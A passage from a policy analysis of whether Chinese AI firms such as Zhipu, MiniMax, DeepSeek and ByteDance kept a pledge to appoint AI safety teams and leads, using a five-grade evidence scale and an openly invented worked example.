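For violations, the measures again refer to other laws, including the three that create the statutory officers. The government is still working out how the system should operate. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) reports that MIIT started a pilot in May 2026 in provincial-level regions that host national AI pilot zones. CAICT has announced plans for standards to support the system and said it would explore opening a review service centre. If it opens one, CAICT could review signatories' projects as well as follow up the Commitments.

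A committee does not automatically satisfy Commitment I. The 2026 measures require service centres to have full-time reviewers, but a company's committee needs only "necessary" personnel, so its members may spend most of their time on other work. The committee also reviews projects submitted to it, a narrower job than the specialist team has under Commitment I. A committee supported by a permanent office would be a much better match. But if the office dates from 2026, the company is at least as likely to have created it because of the new measures as because of the pledge.

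### Do newer frameworks and draft laws propose a safety lead?

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) is the newest official guidance on the subject. 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that TC260 prepared it under CAC's guidance and released it on 14 September 2026. The framework's principles assign safety responsibilities to model developers, service providers and users, but do not mention a safety lead or any other post inside a company. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024), published three months before the pledge, has almost the same principle.

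The state broadcaster's coverage also describes responsibility at the company level. According to 央视新闻's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), companies should build safety into every step from design to withdrawal and improve their internal management and emergency response. Any advice on staffing would belong in the framework's separate sections on management measures and guidelines for developers.

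Even if those sections recommend a safety lead, companies have no legal duty to appoint one. In 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng of the China University of Political Science and Law calls the framework a yardstick that regulators can use when supervising companies, though it is not mandatory. A company might follow the framework because regulators can use it this way, so the pledge would not be the only possible cause of an appointment made after September 2026.

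Legal scholars have also proposed general AI laws. The newest proposal, from Nanjing University in April 2026, is a 13-page "basic law" that leaves most details to later regulations. Concordia AI's summary describes separate obligations for developers, providers, deployers and users, and a list of high-risk activities, but mentions no safety lead. Earlier drafts from groups at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and the China University of Political Science and Law are around 30 pages each, so they have more room for rules on internal posts. None of the three drafts has legal force. Two articles in state media in April 2026 argued against a single national AI law for now, so such a law seems unlikely to create a statutory AI safety lead soon.

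### Where the law and Commitment I overlap

The table compares the legal duties with the parts of Commitment I that concern people and procedures. "Adds" means the legal rule in that row does not clearly require the item.

| Legal rule | Post or body required | Overlap with Commitment I | What Commitment I adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Law (in force 2017; amended October 2025, with effect from January 2026) | Network security officer; also a specialised body at critical infrastructure operators | Protecting AI systems from attack; incident procedures | Assessment of dangerous model behaviour |
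| Data Security Law (2021) and 2024 regulations | Data security officer and management body, if the company handles important data or the personal information of over 10 million people | Protecting training data; data risk assessment | Assessment of risks that do not come from data |
| Personal Information Protection Law (2021) | Personal information protection officer, if the company handles the information of over one million people | Assessing AI that uses personal information | Assessment of risks unrelated to personal information |
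| Algorithm and generative AI rules (2022–2023) | Management systems and, for recommendation algorithms, specialist staff; the filing template also asks about an algorithm safety body and its head | Risk procedures for public services | Risk management during development; safeguards for open-source releases |
| Ethics review measures (2023 and 2026) | Ethics committee of at least seven members for sensitive AI research | Risk review of AI projects; an "organisational structure" | A specialist team and a designated safety lead |

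## How the promise was followed up and how its fulfilment can be checked

CAICT asked signatories to report by 15 March 2025, less than three months after they signed, on what they were doing to fulfil the pledge. According to Concordia AI, the request covered the structure of their safety teams and the datasets they use for safety evaluations. CAICT also encouraged companies to share their methods for evaluating risk, and cited OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as examples.

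Concordia AI's account of the request mentions teams but not safety leads. CAICT may also have asked who the leads were, but no public source shows that it did.

The companies sent their answers to CAICT, which probably knows much more about their safety teams than the public does.

### The website and its 43 practices

In July 2025, CAICT and AIIA opened a website that briefly summarises 43 practices for carrying out the six commitments. CAICT writes in its January 2026 report that 18 companies contributed. The practices cover topics such as the organisation of safety teams, risk management plans, risk baselines, red-teaming methods and emergency response.

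The first three of these topics come straight from Commitment I. Safety leads are not in CAICT's list of topics or Concordia AI's description of the site, so there is no evidence that the site identifies any company's lead.

Concordia AI called the summaries "relatively generic" and found no details of individual companies' practices in them. If that is still true, a visitor to the site can learn who signed but not what kind of safety team each signatory has.

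CAICT said it collected the information to compile best practices that could guide the industry. In its January 2026 report, it says companies need this because information about vulnerabilities, past cases and defences is scattered across companies, and most cannot draw on shared experience when they run into a problem. A summary of common practices suits that purpose better than a ranking of companies would.

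Pooling may also make companies more candid, because a firm can tell CAICT about a small or new safety team without competitors and journalists finding out. CAICT does not make this argument. But pooling prevents outsiders from holding any particular company to what it reported.

In the same report, CAICT notes that Microsoft has published its own transparency report on responsible AI two years in a row. CAICT also mentions that Tencent and Alibaba have set up organisations for AI safety governance, but it does not name these bodies or the people who run them.

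### What outsiders can learn from pooled practices

If one of the 43 summaries describes a safety committee with members from several departments, a reader learns that at least one contributor reported having such a committee. The reader cannot tell how many of the 18 companies reported one, how long the committee has existed, or whether anyone checked that it exists.

Readers cannot work out from the summaries how many companies have a safety team. The 43 practices average about seven for each of the six commitments, but one summary may combine answers from several companies.

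The number of contributors is more useful. If all 18 were among the 22 signatories, at least 13 of the original 17 contributed, even if all five newcomers did. That would be a good response to a voluntary request. But it would not show that 13 companies reported having a safety team, because a company could have contributed only a practice on, for example, data security.

### CAICT's tests cover models, not teams

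When it announced the 2025 Framework, CAICT said it would work with the signatories through further disclosure and "testing and verification" (测试验证). In its January 2026 report, it suggested that future testing, possibly in sandboxes or with third parties, could ensure that companies' disclosures are true and their measures work. This suggests that nobody had systematically verified the 43 practices by then.

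CAICT has done a good deal of testing since the announcement, but it has tested AI models rather than companies' safety teams. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* covers CAICT's evaluation of coding models and the 58-page safety report it released on 24 November 2025. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), an issue of political scientist Jeff Ding's newsletter ChinAI, gives results for 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. CAICT rated two of them high risk, nine medium risk, three low risk and one "controllable".

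Ding notes that CAICT anonymised most of the results it reported. For example, it reported that one Chinese reasoning model's rate of harmful output rose by 200 per cent under attack, but did not name the model. Readers therefore cannot tell which models many of the test results refer to, much as with the 43 practices.

CAICT then invited companies to register for a first batch of 2026 evaluations. It planned to run the tests in June and July, issue certificates and publish the results. The tests Ding highlights cover coding models, development platforms, AI smartphones, automated security tools and the share of coding that AI does on its own. None of them examines who is responsible for safety inside a company.

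These evaluations are closer to Commitment II, on testing models, than to Commitment I. A model could pass or fail whether or not the company has a good safety team. CAICT's planned industry standard on risk management would be more relevant to Commitment I, because it also covers organisation.

Outside organisations also follow AI safety in China. Concordia AI released the 2026 edition of its report *State of AI Safety in China*, with an interactive companion website, on 14 July 2026. Five days later it launched a new version of its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which independently evaluates models. But as of early December 2026, no official company-by-company account of safety teams appeared to exist.

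According to the commentary in AI Frontiers, compliance with such commitments is a key indicator of China's concern about safety. To check compliance with Commitment I, outsiders have to look for evidence about each company themselves.

### How researchers checked the White House commitments

Researchers have already checked how well companies kept a similar American pledge. In 2023 and 2024, 16 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on safety, security and public trust. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 on what they had disclosed by the end of 2024.

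The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. For each company, they collected documents such as blog posts, technical reports and safety policies, and used an AI search tool to find more. They counted only what the companies had published themselves, and excluded leaks, news reports and outside analysis. Two researchers then independently scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs, giving a source and a quotation each time. The whole group settled any disagreements.

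The average score was 53.3 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13.3 per cent. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading developers, averaged 74.4 per cent, while the other companies averaged 40.7 per cent.

One indicator closely resembles Commitment I. The companies had promised to empower their "trust and safety teams". Wang and colleagues counted this promise as met if a company explicitly identified such a team and its documents showed that the team had adequate resources, the authority to address risks, or both. Only Google and Inflection, a start-up, passed. Both had made trust and safety assessments part of their preparations for launching models, and had authorised their teams to use a full range of tools against malicious users.

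OpenAI failed this indicator despite having the highest overall score, while Inflection passed it with an overall score of 36.7 per cent. A company's general record on safety disclosure is therefore a poor guide to whether it has shown that it kept this promise. The indicator was also stricter than Commitment I, which does not require adequate resources or authority.

The study has several limits:

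- **Missing evidence:** A score of zero means that the search found no sufficient evidence, not that the company did nothing. Only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting.
- **Judgement:** The two scorers initially agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 75.6 per cent. The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments.
- **Promises that did not apply:** Companies that made no audio or image models still received full marks for watermarking such content. This helped raise the average for that commitment to 92.2 per cent.
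- **An inconsistent figure:** The average for protecting model weights is 17 per cent in the abstract but 22.9 per cent in the results. The individual scores that the researchers describe fit the lower figure.

Wang and colleagues' main criticism of the pledge is that nobody set up a way to monitor it or inform the public. They suggest, for example, that six months after signing, companies publish a report on what they did for each commitment. They also want companies to say whether they changed anything because of the pledge.

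By that standard, the Chinese pledge was followed up better than the American one, since CAICT asked for information and published a summary within about seven months. Verification was no better, because the summary pools the companies' practices and outsiders cannot trace them to particular companies.

### Five grades of evidence

Wang and colleagues' method needs two changes to work for Commitment I. First, it needs sources beyond companies' own publications, because a safety lead's name may appear only in a news report or a survey answer. Second, it needs a finer scale than yes or no, which would not distinguish a company that names its safety lead from one that names only a team. Each of the seventeen companies therefore gets one of five grades.

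| Grade | What the public record contains | What it suggests about Commitment I |
|---|---|---|
| Named safety lead | The name of a person with stated responsibility for AI safety | The company has very probably designated a lead |
| Named team without a named lead | The name of a unit whose stated work includes AI risk assessment or safety governance | The company has very probably set up a team; its lead is unknown |
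| Described but unnamed structure | An account of who handles AI risk and how, but no named team | The company may have kept the promise, at least on a lenient reading |
| General statement | A claim to have a safety team or to manage AI risk, with no details | Weak evidence that a team exists |
| Nothing found | No relevant information | Unknown |

A company gets the highest grade that the evidence supports. The top grade does not prove that a team exists, because a company could name a safety lead who has no staff. If public records show a lead but no team, the company's entry should note the gap.

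Some cases need a rule:

- A statutory responsible person, such as a data security officer, counts as a safety lead only if a source shows that the person's duties include AI risk.
- A committee counts as a team only if it has staff who do the work between meetings. Otherwise it is a structure, even if it has a name.
- A job title without a person's name does not earn the top grade, although it is good evidence that the post exists.

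These grades measure what a company discloses about its safety team, so a company with a weak team could get the top grade by naming the team's head, and one that kept an excellent team secret would get the lowest. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, grades AI companies on their safety practices more broadly.

Each finding also needs a date and a source, because some sources are more reliable than others. A stock exchange filing that describes a team's duties is better evidence than a slogan on a recruitment page, and a news report that quotes the safety lead is better than one that only mentions the post.

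The date shows whether the team or post existed before December 2024. The possible answers are "yes", "no" and "unknown". An early date does not lower the grade, but it means the pledge cannot be the reason the team or post was created.

### A worked example

Northlake is an invented company that sells customer-service chatbots and is listed on a stock exchange. A search turns up five pieces of evidence.

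| Evidence | Grade on its own | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The annual report for 2023 names a vice-president as data security officer | Nothing found | The report gives this officer no AI duties |
| A job advertisement from August 2024 seeks a model risk assessor for the "AI Safety Centre" | Named team without a named lead | It gives the unit's name and part of its work |
| The company's website in 2025 mentions a "professional AI safety team" | General statement | It does not describe the team's work |
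| A sustainability report from April 2026 explains that the AI Safety Centre tests models and writes risk rules | Named team without a named lead | It confirms the team and describes its work more fully |
| A newspaper interview from September 2026 introduces Lin Yue as head of the centre, in charge of AI safety | Named safety lead | It names the person and states the responsibility |

Northlake's grade is "named safety lead". The interview is the source for the lead, and the sustainability report is the source for the team. Northlake was already hiring for the team in August, so the team existed before December 2024. Nobody outside the company can tell when Lin took charge, so the date for the lead is "unknown".

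Northlake has probably kept its promise to have a safety team and a safety lead. But nothing here suggests that it has them because of the promise, since the team existed before the promise was made and the lead may have been appointed before then too.

If the job advertisement had disappeared from the internet, the earliest mention of the centre by name would be the sustainability report of April 2026. Northlake could still have created the centre before signing, because companies often have a team for years before they write about it. The date for the team would therefore be "unknown", and the grade would stay the same.

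Without the interview, the grade would fall to "named team without a named lead", although nothing inside the company would have changed.

The result would also be less certain if Northlake had signed through a cloud subsidiary, as ByteDance did, and the centre served only another part of the business. CAICT notes in its January 2026 report that AI safety at large companies is usually based in a particular business unit, which has difficulty coordinating the many departments involved.

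### Why "nothing found" does not mean "does not exist"

Commitment I does not require publication, so a company may have told CAICT about its team without telling the public. At least 13 of the original 17 companies probably contributed to the 43 practices. If a search found nothing on five or more of the 17, at least one of those companies would therefore almost certainly have given CAICT some information about its safety work.

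Searches also miss some disclosures. Wang and colleagues found that companies often retire old documents or place important ones several layers deep in their websites. Chinese companies may describe a team only in a social media post or a talk, which search engines may not find.

A company that does not answer questions about its commitments may still have kept some of them. In 2024, a journalist for *MIT Technology Review* asked the first seven signatories of the White House commitments what they had done to keep them. Wang and colleagues note that all but Inflection replied. Yet Inflection was one of only two companies to pass their test on safety teams.

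A company's silence about a safety team is stronger evidence that it has none if companies with teams usually mention them. Suppose 80 of 100 companies have a safety team, only half of those 80 mention it publicly, and none of the other 20 claims to have one. A search would then find no mention of a team at 60 companies, even though 40 of them, or two-thirds, have one.

If 80 of 100 companies have safety teams and nine in ten of those 80 mention them, a search finds nothing on 28 companies, of which eight, or 29 per cent, have a team. These numbers are invented, but the share would be higher if fewer of the companies with teams mentioned them. Finding nothing is therefore weak evidence that a private start-up has no team if it rarely publishes anything except technical papers. It is much stronger evidence, though still not proof, for a listed company that writes at length about AI governance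 every year.

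## The model start-ups: Zhipu, DeepSeek, MiniMax and 01.AI

Zhipu has publicly named a safety team, but not the person who runs it. MiniMax describes how it reviews its products without making clear who is responsible. DeepSeek has published safety work, but this does not show that it has a safety team. 01.AI gave up training the largest models within weeks of signing, but it still has duties under Commitment I.

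The grade "nothing found" is fair only after a thorough search of a company's own sites, its job advertisements and the Chinese press. The entries for DeepSeek and 01.AI are not based on such a search, so both remain ungraded.

### Zhipu's Safety Center

The best evidence on Zhipu, which calls itself Z.ai in English, comes from its own answers to a Future of Life Institute survey for the July 2026 edition of the institute's AI Safety Index. The index compares nine developers and includes survey answers from five companies, of which Zhipu is the only Chinese one.

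Asked about teams that work mainly on technical AI safety research, Zhipu named a "Safety Center" with "10+" full-time technical staff. It described the centre's work as immediate product safety, including safety classifiers (programs that screen a model's inputs or outputs), prevention of jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules) and an "online safety controller". Zhipu did not explain the controller, which is presumably a system that checks or blocks responses while the service is running.

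On the form, companies were asked to distinguish this kind of work from forward-looking research, such as studying the inner workings of models. Zhipu listed none of the latter, so the centre seems to protect current products rather than study what future models might do.

Commitment I calls for a team that handles "AI risk assessment, safety governance and similar work". Zhipu's answer mentions neither assessment nor governance, but a team can hardly prevent jailbreaks without testing how its models fail, which is a form of risk assessment. It is reasonable to count the Safety Center as a safety team, although its known work covers only part of what the commitment describes.

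Zhipu had 937 employees at the end of 2025, so a technical staff of ten would be about 1 per cent of the company. The true share could be much higher, because "10+" has no upper limit and the question left out lawyers, policy staff and content moderators.

### The incident commander

Zhipu also reported that it was well prepared for emergencies. It selected all five measures on the survey's list:

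- It can return a model to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours, and has tested this in the past year.
- It can quickly tighten safeguards or restrict what a model can do, and has tested this too.
- It has held at least one live emergency drill in the past year.
- It has a written plan for AI safety incidents, with a threshold for activating it, a named incident commander and a round-the-clock duty roster.
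- It has contacts at government agencies and a 24-hour procedure for communicating with them about specific risks.

The incident commander is the closest thing to a safety lead in Zhipu's answers, but Zhipu names the commander only in an internal plan and did not publish the name. An incident commander also takes charge once something has gone wrong, while the safety lead in Commitment I is responsible for assessing risks beforehand. One person could do both jobs, or the role of commander could rotate with the duty roster.

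The institute wrote the descriptions of these measures, so Zhipu's answer shows only that the company thought they fitted. Zhipu's sustainability report allows a partial check on the drill. In November 2025, the company rehearsed its response to four data security incidents: a data breach, tampering with core data, a database intrusion and a phishing attack. Zhipu may also have rehearsed what to do if a model behaves dangerously, but the drills it has described would not have tested that.

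### No safety framework yet

Some of Zhipu's answers were less flattering, which makes the others somewhat more believable. Zhipu said it had not commissioned an independent organisation to test its most capable model for dangerous capabilities before release. The form listed that model as GLM-4.6, but Zhipu had already released GLM-4.7 in December 2025, so it is unclear which model the answer covers.

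Zhipu also confirmed that it had not yet published an official safety framework. Under the Seoul commitments, it should have published one by the Paris AI summit in February 2025, so by its own account it was about 17 months late in July 2026.

Commitment I does not require Zhipu to publish a framework, but developers often use these documents to explain who decides whether a model is safe enough to release. Without one, outsiders have to piece together Zhipu's arrangements from a survey and a sustainability report.

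When asked, Zhipu said it had an internal plan to keep artificial general intelligence controllable, safe and beneficial, but had not published it because the field was developing quickly and the solutions were still uncertain. On whistleblowing, it reported no changes since the previous year and skipped the detailed questions, so its 2026 answers do not show who would handle an employee's complaint about safety.

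### How far to trust the survey

Zhipu's answer is good evidence that the Safety Center exists. The institute told companies that it planned to publish all responses in full, so Zhipu had to expect its employees, investors and competitors to read its answer. Inventing a team would have been risky and gained it little.

The answer is weaker evidence of how well the team works. Companies could skip questions and did not have to attach documents. Zhipu gave no web page for the centre, and nobody outside the company appears to have checked its size or work.

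Zhipu did not name a leader, but this should not count heavily against it, because the form called for only a team's name, mission and number of technical staff. OpenAI nevertheless named Johannes Heidecke and Mia Glaese as the leaders of its safety work. Zhipu could also have named a leader and explained whom the centre reports to and whether the centre can delay a release.

The form did not ask when companies founded their teams either, so the date for the Safety Center is "unknown".

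### Zhipu's committees

Zhipu went public in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026. *Zhipu AI Soars in Hong Kong Stock Market Debut* (Lv, 2026) describes it as the world's first developer of large language models to do so. Zhipu's board approved the company's first sustainability report, the *Environmental, Social and Governance Report* (Zhipu, 2026), on 27 March. The report covers the company and all its subsidiaries, so it includes the entity that signed the Commitments.

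Zhipu's most relevant body is the Science and Technology Ethics (Review) Committee, which has overall responsibility for ethical review, writing the rules and overseeing model development. It reviews models before Zhipu develops them and again before launch.

Zhipu also says the committee drafts service agreements, monitors public opinion around the clock, prepares a three-tier emergency plan and organises drills. A committee that met only occasionally could not do all this, so this one must either have its own staff or pass the work to other departments. Zhipu does not explain which, so for now the committee counts as a structure rather than a team.

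Much of the work Zhipu describes under ethics is content control. Its systems check text against a database of more than 500,000 sensitive terms, and the people who label its training data follow rules based on "core socialist values". Zhipu also has a "Blue Team" that tests its defences against attack. This team may belong to the Safety Center, but Zhipu does not say so.

The report gives no founding date for the ethics committee, which the 2023 ethics measures probably required anyway.

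A second body, the Security, Compliance and Technical Assurance Committee, has a chair, a deputy chair and three sub-committees, for information security, data security and personal information protection. These are almost exactly the areas in which Chinese law requires a responsible officer. The committee's management system also includes algorithm security and content security, but neither has a sub-committee. Zhipu also mentions a data security team that supervises data security and personal information protection, work that corresponds to legal duties too.

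Zhipu's security committee was active by 26 February 2025, about two months after the signing. On that day, Zhipu trained the committee's contacts in each business line to check the privacy compliance of mobile apps. Zhipu could have set up the committee in response to the pledge, but the committee's structure and the subject of the training suggest that the main aim was to comply with the law.

Zhipu lists the posts of chair and deputy chair but does not name the people who hold them or the members of the ethics committee. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the chair or deputy chair is also the company's safety lead.

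The Safety Center does not appear in the chapters on ethics and information security, where a reader would expect it. It may be newer than the report, or too small for Zhipu to mention. Zhipu may also translate the unit's name differently elsewhere, for example as "Security Center".

### Zhipu's board and procedures

Zhipu's board has an ESG and Strategy Committee of three directors, which studies the company's environmental, social and governance risks. "Science and Technology Ethics and AI Security" is one of the 22 topics that Zhipu considers material, so the committee is at least aware of AI safety as an issue.

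The committee may not hear about it regularly. Zhipu planned to set up a working group to report to the directors but had not yet done so. Zhipu also does not describe a reporting line from the ethics committee or the Safety Center to the board.

The evidence on procedures is better. Zhipu has internal policies on ethics review, monitoring algorithms, assessing their security, updating them and retiring models. Commitment I calls for risk management across a system's life cycle, and these policies cover most of it. Zhipu also holds a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The standard requires top management to assign responsibility for the management system, so the certificate is indirect evidence that somebody at Zhipu holds that responsibility.

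The evidence on risk baselines is mixed. Zhipu sets "red lines" that prohibit the use of its technology in lethal autonomous weapons or in surveillance that violates citizens' privacy. These limit what customers may do with a model. A baseline for the model itself, such as a level of hacking ability above which Zhipu would not release it, would be much more informative.

Zhipu's grade is "named team without a named lead". The evidence for the team comes from the survey, and the sustainability report suggests that the company has a wider structure for managing AI risk. Zhipu has very probably kept its promise to have a team. It may well have a safety lead too, but it has not publicly named one.

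### MiniMax's reviews without reviewers

MiniMax went public on 9 January 2026, one day after Zhipu. The sustainability report in MiniMax's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes reviews of the company's products at every stage from project start to discontinuation. The reviews cover ethics, security and "cultural compliance", and staff have an online tool for carrying them out. MiniMax lists AI ethics review among its core capabilities, alongside content security, algorithm and model security, and data protection.

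MiniMax describes its review process in some detail but does not say which department conducts the reviews, whether an ethics committee makes the decisions, or who can reject a product.

MiniMax is more specific about data. It has "dedicated data protection officers" and departments responsible for data security and personal information. It states no role for any of them in AI risk, so they do not count as a safety lead or team under the grading rules.

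The law also gives reason to expect these posts. According to the Chinese edition of its annual report, MiniMax has had more than 236 million users in over 200 countries and regions. Many are outside China, but MiniMax very probably still has enough users in China to need a personal information protection officer.

MiniMax also has a company-wide system for managing risk. Business teams identify and handle risks day to day, the legal team designs and coordinates the system, and internal audit independently checks whether it works. Legal staff gather information through interviews and questionnaires, and serious incidents go straight to management. The board's audit committee oversees environmental, social and governance risks.

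If the product reviews are part of this system, MiniMax's organisational structure might satisfy Commitment I on a lenient reading. But the company defines the system's scope as strategic, operational, financial, compliance, information security and ESG risks. The risk that a model helps someone plan an attack could come under several of these headings, and MiniMax does not explain who would assess it.

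AI safety is also less prominent in MiniMax's stated priorities than in Zhipu's. MiniMax lists 24 material issues, including product responsibility and "Information Security and Privacy Protection" but not AI safety or ethics. Its board has committees for audit, remuneration, nominations and corporate governance. Any of these could discuss AI safety, but none appears to have been set up for that purpose.

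The company's other documents add little. MiniMax's listing document describes the executive director Zhou Yucong as responsible for research and development of visual models. Zhou is also the legal representative of Shanghai MiniMax, a group company. A legal representative is the person who acts in a Chinese company's name. The role is not a safety post, and having a legal representative does not mean that anyone has assessed the company's models.

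MiniMax says on its *Transparency* page that it is committed to "safe and responsible AI services". The page also links to a summary, required by the EU's AI Act, of the data used to train the company's M3 model. The page is undated and does not mention a team or a responsible person.

MiniMax's grade is a borderline "general statement". The company describes its reviews more fully than most general statements do, but the next grade up requires it to say who handles AI risk as well as how. One sentence naming the department in charge would be enough to raise the grade. The grade is based mainly on the sustainability report, so evidence elsewhere in the company's filings could also change it.

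As a Seoul signatory, MiniMax has less excuse for this gap than a company that made only the Chinese promise.

### DeepSeek: safety work without a visible team

In September 2025, *Nature* published DeepSeek's paper on its R1 reasoning model. The paper included safety tests in several languages and against jailbreaks. DeepSeek rated the model's built-in safety as moderate compared with other leading models, and found that adding an external risk control system made it safer.

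According to the Future of Life Institute, DeepSeek also helped draft a voluntary national standard on basic security requirements for generative AI services. The standard covers training data, models and safety assessments, but does not mention frontier risks.

Somebody at DeepSeek therefore knows how to test a model and what Chinese regulators expect. That person might work in a safety team, or might be a researcher who ran the tests alongside other work. A technical paper can be good evidence for Commitment II, on testing, without showing that the company has a specialist team.

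DeepSeek's Wu Shaoqing co-wrote an article in *Science* about China's AI rules. This shows that the company employs someone who works on regulation, but the byline alone does not show whether Wu is in charge of AI safety.

DeepSeek was one of the nine developers in the July 2026 index, but the index includes no survey answers from it, and so no equivalent of Zhipu's statement about the Safety Center. Alibaba, xAI and the French developer Mistral have no published answers either.

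The government probably knows more than the public. Because DeepSeek runs a popular chatbot in China, its algorithm filing very probably names someone in charge of algorithm safety, although that person may mainly work to keep prohibited content out of the chatbot's answers.

DeepSeek remains ungraded, and whether it has a safety team or safety lead is "unknown". A job advertisement for a named safety unit, or an interview with the unit's head, would be better evidence about Commitment I than more test results.

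### What is left to check at 01.AI

In January 2025, only weeks after 01.AI signed the Commitments, its founder, Kai-Fu Lee, said the company would stop training the largest models and concentrate on smaller ones and applications. The promise may therefore no longer matter for 01.AI.

Commitment I applies to 01.AI because it covers deployment as well as development and has no minimum model size. A company that sells AI applications to businesses has to consider whether they leak data, give dangerous advice or take actions the customer did not intend, even if another developer trained the underlying model. CAICT's count of 22 signatories suggests that 01.AI is still one of them.

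The change of business affects what kind of team would suit the company. A company that adapts existing models has less reason to employ specialists in the dangerous capabilities of new ones. It needs people who can choose a suitable model, test the finished application and respond when something goes wrong. At a small firm, one responsible manager and a few engineers might be enough.

The retreat matters more for the Seoul commitments, which cover only frontier models. A company that no longer develops any could argue that it has little left to put in a safety framework. A public statement from 01.AI that it has stopped developing them would still help outsiders, who otherwise can't tell whether a company without a framework has stopped building frontier models or ignored its promise.

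For Commitment I, it is unknown who at 01.AI assesses the risks of the applications it sells and who is in charge of that work, and the company remains ungraded.

### The four firms compared

| Firm | Grade | Main evidence and date | Safety lead | In place before December 2024? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | Named team without a named lead | Safety Center, in its answers to the Future of Life Institute (July 2026); ethics and security committees, in its *Environmental, Social and Governance Report* (March 2026) | Unknown | Unknown |
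| MiniMax | General statement | Product reviews and AI ethics review, in the annual report from MiniMax (April 2026) | Unknown | Unknown |
| DeepSeek | Not graded | Safety tests in its *Nature* paper (September 2025); work on a national standard, noted by the Future of Life Institute (July 2026) | Unknown | Unknown |
| 01.AI | Not graded | None on a team or lead | Unknown | Unknown |

Size explains some of these differences. MiniMax had 415 full-time employees at the end of 2025, fewer than half as many as Zhipu, so a ten-person safety team would be a larger share of its staff. But size cannot explain why neither company has publicly identified a safety lead, since either could give an existing manager the job and publish the name at almost no expense. Stock-exchange rules explain more. Hong Kong requires listed companies to report on environmental, social and governance matters, which is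 why Zhipu and MiniMax have published so much about their committees and risk management. The exchange's reporting code covers energy, employment, suppliers, product responsibility and corruption but has no item on AI safety, so MiniMax's disclosures include its 2025 electricity use (1,020,224 kilowatt-hours) but not who decides whether its models are safe to release.

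## The technology groups: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, Ant and Huawei

ByteDance has a publicly known safety lead, Yan Lin, who took charge of a new model-safety department in October 2026. Alibaba divides the work between its model developers and its security team. CAICT says Tencent has an organisation for AI safety governance but does not name it. Company reports and the Chinese press have not been thoroughly searched for Baidu, Ant and Huawei, so these three remain ungraded, like DeepSeek and 01.AI.

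### Old departments and new risks

Large technology companies had departments for network security, content review and data protection long before 2024, partly because the law required them. The presence of such a department at any of the six groups is therefore little evidence of an AI safety team, unless the department's work has been extended to the risks of AI models.

*字节跳动Seed成立安全与对齐部门，聚焦智能体安全与前沿风险* (杨, 2026) relays a report by the Shanghai newspaper The Paper that Chinese research teams had mostly placed their work on safety and alignment (getting a model to act as people intend) inside company-wide security and compliance systems. That arrangement can satisfy Commitment I, but it is hard to tell from outside whether anyone in those systems tests models. A compliance department with hundreds of staff may have five people who test models and not mention them publicly. Another may add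 "AI" to its list of duties without hiring anyone who can test a model.

The best sign of an extended remit is a task that the older departments did not have, such as testing whether a model helps with weapons or whether an AI agent stays within its permissions. Screening a chatbot's answers for prohibited content is a borderline case, because it deals with an AI risk but a company could give the job to its existing content reviewers and change little else.

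Comparing a company's reports from different years can also suggest when its security department took on model testing, which a single report cannot show. If the sustainability report for 2023 describes the department without mentioning models, and the report for 2025 adds model testing, the company probably extended the department's work between the two.

### ByteDance's data department

ByteDance created two departments in 2026 that could be taken for its safety team, and the more senior one does little safety work. In August, Chinese media reported a new top-level department called AI数据与安全 under Wang Yinglei (Adam Wang). TechNode, an English-language site on Chinese technology, translated the name as "AI data and safety". Cheng's *After Seed and Flow, ByteDance builds a new AI unit around data*, adapted from the Chinese outlet 36Kr, uses "security" instead of "safety".

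The department's main job is to supply training data. According to 凤凰网科技's *字节跳动成立AI数据与安全一级部门，王赢磊任负责人* (2026), it serves all of ByteDance's large models by setting data standards, finding, buying, generating and cleaning data, and checking its quality. It ranks alongside Seed (which develops the models), Flow (which builds AI products) and Douyin (the Chinese counterpart of TikTok).

One of its forerunners was a data team that Fu Yue, a member of TikTok's founding team, set up in 2023. Cheng reports that the team began with around 100 people. It supported TikTok and Dola, the overseas version of ByteDance's Doubao chatbot, and later took over data procurement and quality control for Seed. In early June 2026, ByteDance began merging the team with the group's data platform and with staff from a separate data platform under Flow. The company was still working out the new department's structure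 and staffing in August.

Very little of the reported work is about safety. The 2023 team included security and compliance staff, along with product managers, data engineers, buyers and quality controllers. The security and compliance staff presumably checked whether ByteDance could lawfully use a dataset and whether outsiders could access it. They may be a small minority today, since the data organisation has about 1,000 people. None of the three accounts describes anyone in the department assessing what a finished model can do.

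ByteDance's reasons for investing in data also have little to do with safety. In late July, its founder, Zhang Yiming, told Seed's staff that the company would "firmly reject distillation", or training a model on another model's answers. A developer that rules this out needs more data of its own. ByteDance also requires return-on-investment calculations for individual data projects, which would be an odd test for a safety team's work.

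Wang's previous jobs are the best evidence for a larger safety role, but they do not show what Wang is responsible for now. Before taking this post, Wang ran TikTok's live-streaming business and its platform responsibility work, which presumably included dealing with harmful content. 36Kr's account also comes from unnamed sources, and ByteDance had not answered its request for comment when the article appeared.

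On this evidence, Wang is not a safety lead under Commitment I, and the department is not a safety team. Its work is more relevant to Commitment III, on protecting training data. This assessment could change if ByteDance explained that 安全 in the department's name includes testing models.

### ByteDance's safety department

The second department fits Commitment I much better. On 13 October 2026, The Paper reported on an internal email announcing a department called Seed Model-Alignment & Preparedness. According to TechNode's *ByteDance’s Seed AI lab creates dedicated model safety and alignment department* (2026), Yan Lin leads it and reports to Wu Yonghui, the head of Seed. Its staff will write specifications for how models should behave, develop safety evaluations, carry out alignment training, build protective systems and monitor risks.

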